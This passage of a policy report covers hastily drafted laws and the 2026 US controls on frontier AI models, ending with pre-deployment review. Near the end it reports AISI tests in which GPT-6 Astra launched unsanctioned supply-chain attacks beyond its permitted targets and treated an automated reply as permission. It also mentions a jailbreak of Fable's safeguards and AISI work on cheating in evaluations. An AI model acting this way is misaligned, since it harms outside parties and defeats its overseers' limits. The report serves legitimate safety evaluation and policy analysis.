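The drafters took advice from a narrow group. Democrats relied heavily on Arthur Levitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who had tried and failed to restrict auditors' consulting less than two years earlier. The accounting firms that had defeated him could not do so again, because Enron's auditor was collapsing too. Roberta Romano argues that existing research suggested the four rules would do little for investors, and that Congress either missed or ignored it.

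Her evidence about the process is strong, but her evidence about the results is weaker because it came mostly from studies of companies before the Act. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and could not determine whether the Act had done more good than harm. The Act's direct costs were large and fell disproportionately on small companies. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not establish that the Act was the cause. Surveyed executives and investors were less critical of the law than its political critics were. *Criticizing the Critics* (Brown, 2006) concedes that the drafting was uneven but argues that the Act improved how companies were run. "Quack" is therefore a fair description of how Congress chose some of the rules, but nobody has shown that it describes their effects.

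Section 404, which made companies pay auditors to check their internal safeguards against error and fraud, drew the most complaints. Regulators and Congress corrected it fairly quickly. The SEC kept postponing the requirement for companies worth less than $75 million until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. For other companies, a new board that oversees auditors replaced its 2004 standard with a looser one in 2007, and most companies in an SEC survey said this had cut their costs by a quarter or more. Coates and Srinivasan argue that Congress intended such adjustments, since it gave the board power to relax its own rules.

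Romano warned that mistakes are much harder to fix in a statute than in an agency's rules. The Act's later history is consistent with that. The details Congress delegated changed within a few years, while the rules on auditors and audit committees that it wrote into the Act hardly changed in ten, though that may also be because they were good rules. But Romano's account of earlier laws suggests that haste matters less. Congress passed the securities laws of the 1930s after years of hearings, and she thinks they also misread the crisis and cost more than they were worth.

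### Laws with an expiry date

Several emergency laws have included sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act went through Parliament within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and was due to lapse after six months. Instead, Parliament renewed it in one form or another, year after year, and moved many of its provisions into a permanent Act in 2000. Baker valued the annual debates, but Brice Dickson, a law professor in Belfast, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that they were short, that MPs saw little evidence of how the law had worked, and that nobody properly asked whether ordinary law would be enough. The seven-day detention power suffered a setback at the European Court of Human Rights, not in a renewal vote.

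The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. House leaders had replaced the version that the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved. Congress set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006.

One of the two that stayed temporary was section 215, which let investigators demand business records. From 2006, a secret court accepted that it allowed the National Security Agency to collect the records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The programme was secret, so Congress extended the section several times without any public debate on bulk collection. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, exposed the programme in 2013. The next year a federal oversight board reported that it had found no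 terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the section lapse.

The expiry date eventually helped by forcing a vote that the programme's defenders could not avoid. Congress had renewed the law several times before, but by 2015 people knew what they were being asked to renew. The 2006 renewal was also useful, because it ordered an audit of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The PATRIOT Act had expanded the use of these letters without setting an expiry date for the expansion, and in 2007 the auditors reported widespread misuse.

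### The EU AI Act's late addition

A bill that passes at normal speed can still contain hurried parts. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, told the Lords committee that in 2002 ministers added a clause on support for destitute asylum seekers to an ordinary immigration bill at a very late stage. The Commons had less than fifteen minutes to debate the clause, and the country's highest court later found it unworkable.

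The rules for general-purpose models were a late addition to the EU AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. A system that screened job applicants, for instance, was "high-risk" and would need documentation, risk management and human oversight. The proposal had no clear category for a model that could screen applicants, write poems and debug software. National governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose systems in late 2021. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted for specific requirements for the models themselves.

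That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators settled the matter in a long session in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Those whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train would also have to evaluate and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation.

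So far, the older part of the Act has caused more trouble than this chapter, even though this chapter was written in more haste. The high-risk duties had been under discussion since 2021 and were due to start in August 2026. To comply, companies needed technical standards that turned phrases such as "human oversight" into things an engineer could do, and the European standards bodies had not finished them. The newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that negotiators agreed at 4.30 a.m. on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties. This amendment, the AI Omnibus, moved them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

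Lobbying also contributed to the delay. The same article reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied to exempt regulated products from the Act altogether, and that France and Italy backed him. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, and job applicants would wait another sixteen months for the protection.

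The duties for general-purpose models did start on schedule, in August 2025, but this shows only that a few large developers could begin to comply. The code of practice that explains the duties came out more than two months late, and the Commission could not fine anyone under the chapter until August 2026, so it is too early to say whether the rules catch real dangers. The comparison is still useful, because the long-debated rules depended on further work that someone else had not finished, and thousands of companies had to wait for it.

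### Colorado, 2024

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI without any disaster to prompt it. Senators introduced the bill in April 2024, and the legislature passed it four weeks later, just as its annual session ended. The sponsors drew on the work of a multi-state group of legislators, so the text was not improvised. However, a similar bill from that group failed in Connecticut the same month.

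*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act imposed a duty of care on developers and users of AI systems. An employer or bank that used AI in important decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including by assessing its systems and notifying the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 but listed his reservations in an accompanying letter. He asked legislators to improve the Act before it took effect in February 2026.

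Colorado's legislators couldn't agree how to revise the state's AI Act. A rewrite failed in the spring of 2025, and in August a special session delayed the Act's start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but keeps notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a right to human review. By December 2026, two and a half years after Governor Jared Polis signed the original, neither version had taken effect.

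The long gap before the Act's start date let businesses object before they had spent much on compliance. Companies that expected the Act to cost them money had strong reason to lobby during that time, and nobody yet had benefits from it to defend.

### Which faults recurred, and who fixed them

| Law | Speed | Main fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Under 3 months from the thalidomide reports | Fewer and later new drugs (extent disputed) | Faster review from 1992 |
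| Dangerous Dogs Act, 1991 | About 2 months from the attacks | Killed harmless dogs, missed most dangerous ones | Partial, in 1997 and 2014 |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 45 days from the attacks | Allowed secret bulk collection of phone records | Ended in 2015 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | 8 months from Enron's bankruptcy | Heavy audit costs for small companies | Looser rules in 2007, exemption in 2010 |
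| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 32 months from proposal to political deal | Relied on unfinished standards | Postponed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 6 months from Parliament's vote to political deal | Too early to judge | None so far |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | 4 weeks from introduction to passage | Duties that legislators could not agree how to apply | Delayed in 2025, replaced in 2026 |

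The most common fault in the hasty laws was that the rule fit the danger poorly. Legislators banned the dog breeds in the news, or passed a reform that someone had already prepared. We would expect this if emergencies mainly speed up the choice of a plan. Adopting an existing plan isn't always a disaster, since the requirement to prove that drugs work had also been prepared in advance.

A second fault is that governments use emergency powers for purposes nobody discussed when the law passed. Section 215 is one example. Another is a British terrorism Act that Parliament took about a month to pass after the 11 September attacks. In 2008 the government used it to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank.

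The faults most closely tied to implementation appeared no matter how quickly a law was passed. Congress spent eight months on Sarbanes-Oxley and underestimated what small companies would pay to comply. The EU spent years on its rules for high-risk AI and still set a start date that its standards bodies could not meet. In this small and biased sample, the time legislators spent on a law predicted how it turned out less well than whether anyone had worked out how people would comply with it.

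Correction came soonest where a regulator could change the details without a new statute, as the audit board did, and where the people burdened by the law were organised. In the dogs case, owners got relief in six years, while victims of attacks in private homes waited almost 23. That fits the suspicion that rules that block harmless things get fixed sooner than rules that fail to cover dangerous ones. Secrecy made matters worse under the PATRIOT Act, because a renewal vote is of little use to people who don't know how the law is being applied.

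The main structures mostly survived. The proof-of-effectiveness rule, the breed list and the audit board are all still in place. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early policy choices tend to set the path for later ones, but these three may have survived for different reasons, and only the breed list looks much like that kind of lock-in.

None of these corrections was fast compared with the pace of AI development. Colorado took fifteen months to make its first change, which only delayed a law that had not yet taken effect. Among rules already in force, the audit board made the quickest correction, replacing its standard three years after issuing it.

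## How did the US government improvise controls on AI models in 2026?

The strictest control the United States government placed on AI models in 2026 lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department sent one company a letter, using export powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, and the company switched off two models the same evening. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that created only a voluntary review.

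### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software, and chose not to release it to the public. It gave access to a small group of partners, including technology companies and banks, through Project Glasswing. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. At the time, the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, the company it most needed to consult, over a Pentagon contract.

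The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The draft invited developers to give the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, and the final order cut this to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

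### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, with a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would use the model first.

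The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, and that a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology might have seemed the natural choice.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as many reports said, so the public could wait considerably longer. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose review lasted 50 days could not sue under it to enforce the limit.

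The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model or provide new money. The paper warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each welcomed the order as an important step. They had good reason to, since the order was voluntary and promised a known procedure at a time when officials were already asking to see their models.

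Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the order a "small-medium sized" mistake. Ball thought it laid the foundations for a licensing system, and he objected most to the secrecy. Few AI researchers have security clearances, so if the threshold for coverage is classified, the people training a model won't know whether the order applies to it. Ball also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. The White House described the order's purpose as securing critical infrastructure and the government's own systems, so it could answer that the time is for protecting the model's likely targets. It has no similar answer to Ball's point about researchers without clearances.

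The other critic, Neil Chilson, approved of the shorter window and of the clause rejecting mandatory licences. But he objected to the order's lack of deadlines for officials to decide whether a model is covered and to give their views on its trusted partners. An official could therefore delay a release for months without exceeding the 30 days, and Chilson feared that the government could use these gaps to favour some companies over others.

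It was also unclear how voluntary the review would be. Levi, Ridgway and other lawyers at Skadden expected companies that stayed out to be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Mowshowitz called the review effectively a licensing requirement. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly supported the order but warned that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

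### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners doing defensive security work.

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

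"Foreign person" included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

### Why export law fits an online service badly

Export controls usually start with a published list, which a company that sells advanced chips can check to see whether it needs a licence to ship them to a given country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, can also bypass the list by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that particular exports need a licence. This is quick, and nobody else has to see the letter.

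In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

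Both powers are based on the assumption that something crosses a border. When someone in Toronto asks Fable to fix a program, the answer goes to Canada but the model stays on its server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not.

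Commerce could get around part of this with the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The rule makes sense for an engineer who studies a blueprint and could take the knowledge home, but it is harder to apply to someone who types a question and gets an answer. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is debatable whether existing powers extend that far.

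Lutnick's licence requirement also covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons, whereas section 744.22 concerns a short list of adversaries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

Nationality also has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. The letter, as written, was a flawed control whether or not the danger was real, because it left an American criminal free to use Fable but barred a British hospital from using it to repair its software.

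### What set it off

Everyone agrees that the letter followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

According to officials and press reports, the administration believes the jailbreak could give ordinary users hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep for trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials also say Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. If the officials are right, the letter was less sudden than it looked.

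Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the episode a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model.

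The last point would be damaging if independent testers confirmed it, because a licence for Fable can't keep an ability from foreign spies if a Chinese model already has it. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but even very strong safeguards could be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

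A second explanation involves China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which raised fears that the group could copy the model's abilities. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a different worry, that one of Anthropic's approved partners, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too closely linked to China.

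Unlike the jailbreak, these concerns would explain why the letter covered Mythos, which was already limited to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass, and why officials chose a law about foreigners. That makes the Chinese connection plausible, but Commerce may simply have used the strongest power it had and named both models because they were nearly the same.

### For and against the letter

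If Fable's safeguards really had failed that Friday, criminals might have spent the weekend breaking into hospitals and banks, and the government could not have undone the harm on Monday. Switching the models off for a few weeks, by contrast, was easy to reverse. Hoefer similarly argues about foreign access that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean acting too late.

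Officials also had no better law to use. The framework was not due until August and would be voluntary. They could have asked Anthropic to pause the models, but if their account is right, the company hadn't taken the warning seriously. Officials then reversed the decision quickly. Anthropic's technical staff met them on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again, and on 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models.

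As a result of the talks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, some users reported within days of Fable's return that it performed worse.

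The case against the letter is mostly about how the government made the decision. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies. A company facing a control like this needs most of these answers on the first day to know what to fix and whom to persuade.

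In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but he had published no standard for granting one, and Anthropic had no obvious way to challenge the finding behind the letter. The partial relief of 26 June was just as discretionary. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

Anthropic objected to the process, but Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block releases. Anthropic also warned that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

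The immediate harm to customers was probably modest, because Fable had been available for only three days and they could go back to an older model. The partners using Mythos to defend their systems lost more. Some customers sued. Mayer Brown reports that one, a company with employees in Canada, asked the court to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers.

The longer-term harm is that businesses now have to plan for a model suddenly becoming unavailable. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that they consider open models they can own. If many follow this advice, the government will have pushed customers towards models that nobody can recall.

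### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to hold back the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

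On 26 June, the same day that restrictions on Mythos were partly eased, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to have officials approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was cooperating because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model generally on 9 July.

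OpenAI also faced limits despite being on better terms with the White House, which makes it less likely that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. Still, the government made a request to OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with prosecution. The difference might reflect hostility, or only that Anthropic's models were already on the market.

The request carried no penalty, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models. When Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any requirement for government approval.

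### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it was complete but would not say what it contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official explained that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

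On 4 August, the White House went through its AI model evaluation framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

What the public knows about the framework comes mainly from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives the fullest account:

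- It covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition had a clear definition.
- A developer may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and the model should be nearly ready to launch.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, rather than a single body.
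- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own staff have limited access to it.

The limit on staff access may be the most important of these, because it would briefly restrict internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Most proposals for reviewing models ignore internal deployment, but a developer may have been using a model internally for months before a review that starts shortly before launch.

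The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models that most worry US officials include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but a voluntary American review was never likely to cover those. The omission matters more for American developers of open models. Some would welcome the freedom, but others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

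These accounts date from early August 2026. As of December, federal review is still based on the same order, so participation is voluntary and the threshold is classified. But the framework is unpublished, and officials can change it without telling anyone outside the process. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence how many models the government has reviewed, what it found, or whether it has ever asked a developer to wait longer than 30 days.

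### What more time would have fixed

Haste is a likely cause of any fault that another month would have removed. The total shutdown is probably one of these, because with some notice Anthropic could have tried to build nationality checks or proposed a narrower restriction. Officials could also have used the time to compare Fable with other models, as Anthropic did in the two weeks after they acted. But a real emergency might not have allowed a month, so whether officials were too hasty depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak and on how long they had known about it.

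The Commerce Department had to treat an answer from a server as an export and sort users by nationality because it lacked a suitable legal power. More time would not have fixed these faults. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could at least have published a temporary control with technical thresholds that applied to every developer. That would have been fairer to Anthropic, but it would still have relied on export law.

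The decision to keep the framework private had little to do with haste, because the agencies had 60 days and met their deadline. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, since developers might train their models to pass them and adversaries might learn what the government considers dangerous, but it doesn't apply to the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners. Secrecy also makes haste harder to detect, because officials might have left definitions vague either on purpose or in a rush.

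Politics explains part of the late start. In January 2025, Trump repealed an order by President Biden that had given agencies some similar tasks. Senator Mark Warner criticized the administration for having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". The quarrel of May 2026 mattered less, because even if Trump had signed the order on 21 May, the framework would have been due on 20 July, too late for Fable. The delay also did little to improve the text. Ball found the signed order almost identical to the leaked draft apart from the shorter window, and it still had the gaps that worried Chilson.

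The events of June 2026 support the worry that officials will use whatever power is available to impose hasty controls. They give little support to the worry that bad controls persist, at least for the letter itself. A wealthy company with a strong complaint got its controls lifted in 18 days. The practice around the letter has proved more durable. Hoefer warns that individual enforcement decisions can build up until they work like a rule that nobody debated, and within two weeks of the letter OpenAI was letting officials approve its customers. Lifting the controls also didn't settle whether Commerce had the power to impose them, so it could send another company the same letter.

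## What can a review before release find, and what does it miss?

The dispute over Fable 5 in June was about how much damage someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards, and officials were still trying to find this out after the model had gone on sale. In a pre-deployment review, a government or outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The review starts when a model reaches a trigger threshold. Reviewers get access to the model, test it and try to draw out everything it can do. Somebody then judges whether the results are acceptable, may impose conditions on the release, and ideally checks afterwards whether the judgement was right.

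Much of the public evidence on how well pre-release review works comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release.

### When does a review start?

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing power used in training. The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations. American proposals have mostly set the line ten times higher, at 10^26. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) finds the 10^26 threshold in the previous federal rule, California's failed bill SB 1047, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress.

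By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American one.

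A developer can work out how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, and a threshold based on that amount spares companies that could never afford such a large run. Haydn Belfield admits that regulating models by ability would be more direct, but companies often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, so he treats computing power as a stand-in for ability.

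Training compute becomes a worse proxy for a model's abilities as developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less of it. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for a given hacking ability halved every year, it would fall tenfold in log2(10), or about 3.3, years. A model trained just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could then do what had once taken 10^26.

Later training is probably a bigger problem. After the main training run, developers usually train a model further on narrower material, such as programming problems that a computer can score. A model's main run might take 9 × 10^25 operations, followed by 2 × 10^24 on hacking exercises. The total, 9.2 × 10^25, would still be below the American threshold, although the last 2% may have taken the model from mediocre to very good at hacking. Michelle De Mooy, who calls computing power "a screen, not a definition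 of risk", adds that companies can also plan their training to stay under a threshold.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. It catches the effects of later training if somebody repeats the tests, but nobody can apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. The test results may also be inconclusive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. A company that treats "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold will sometimes restrict a model that is less dangerous than it feared, while a company that doesn't can pass a model because the tests were too weak to settle the question.

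De Mooy proposes that the government publish a computing or capability screen so that developers know whether to expect a review, keep its detailed tests secret, and review models again after any major further training. Export rules on encryption worked this way for decades, with a public limit on key length and classified methods of assessment. Her plan would meet Dean Ball's objection that researchers without security clearances can't tell whether the federal review covers their model.

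### Access and effort

What reviewers find depends on how much access the developer gives them. If they get only the public version, its filters against dangerous use will block many of the requests they most want to test. AISI has been able to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with these filters switched off. It has had less access to some models' written reasoning, so its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis. Belfield thinks reviewers may eventually need the model's weights.

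Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A poor score may mean that the model is weak, or that the reviewers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. AISI found that letting models use more computing power during a test changed how capable they seemed and how fast frontier AI appeared to improve.

The risk also depends on how many attempts someone can make. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2 and ten attempts, that is about 89%, so a model that succeeds 20% of the time in a review could be a fairly dependable tool for a criminal willing to keep trying. The real figure is probably lower, because attempts aren't fully independent and a failed one may alert the target.

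### What AISI's tests found

AISI measures hacking ability partly with 95 short tasks in four grades of difficulty. It says that expert tasks typically require more than ten years of human experience, and that models first completed tasks at that level in 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

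The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long series of steps. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step break-in to a company's network. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive research. The table combines figures from Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

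| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
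| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Success rates measured over ten attempts are very uncertain. On The Last Ones, a standard 95% interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60% for the earlier Mythos version and about 31% to 83% for the newer one. These intervals overlap so much that the scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, and that makes the improvement more believable.

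AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, are much clearer. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

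This doesn't prove that the models could break into a real company with similar defences. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and one of its usual protections was off. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why only the newer models succeeded. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also suggested that the simulated network may be more secure than many companies' own, which would make theirs easier targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

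Reviewers also want to know what a model will do without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, run before Astra's release. AISI gave models a hacking exercise in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so nothing real was at risk. It counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that others rely on, against targets outside the exercise. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

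The 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers and was looking for a type of behaviour it knew from earlier incidents. Vague instructions may also have raised the figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were permitted targets, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. This detail, which AISI learned by reading the transcripts, is more useful for fixing the problem than the percentage.

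### From results to a decision

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Belfield points out that nuclear power stations already need one, and proposes that AI developers write them too.

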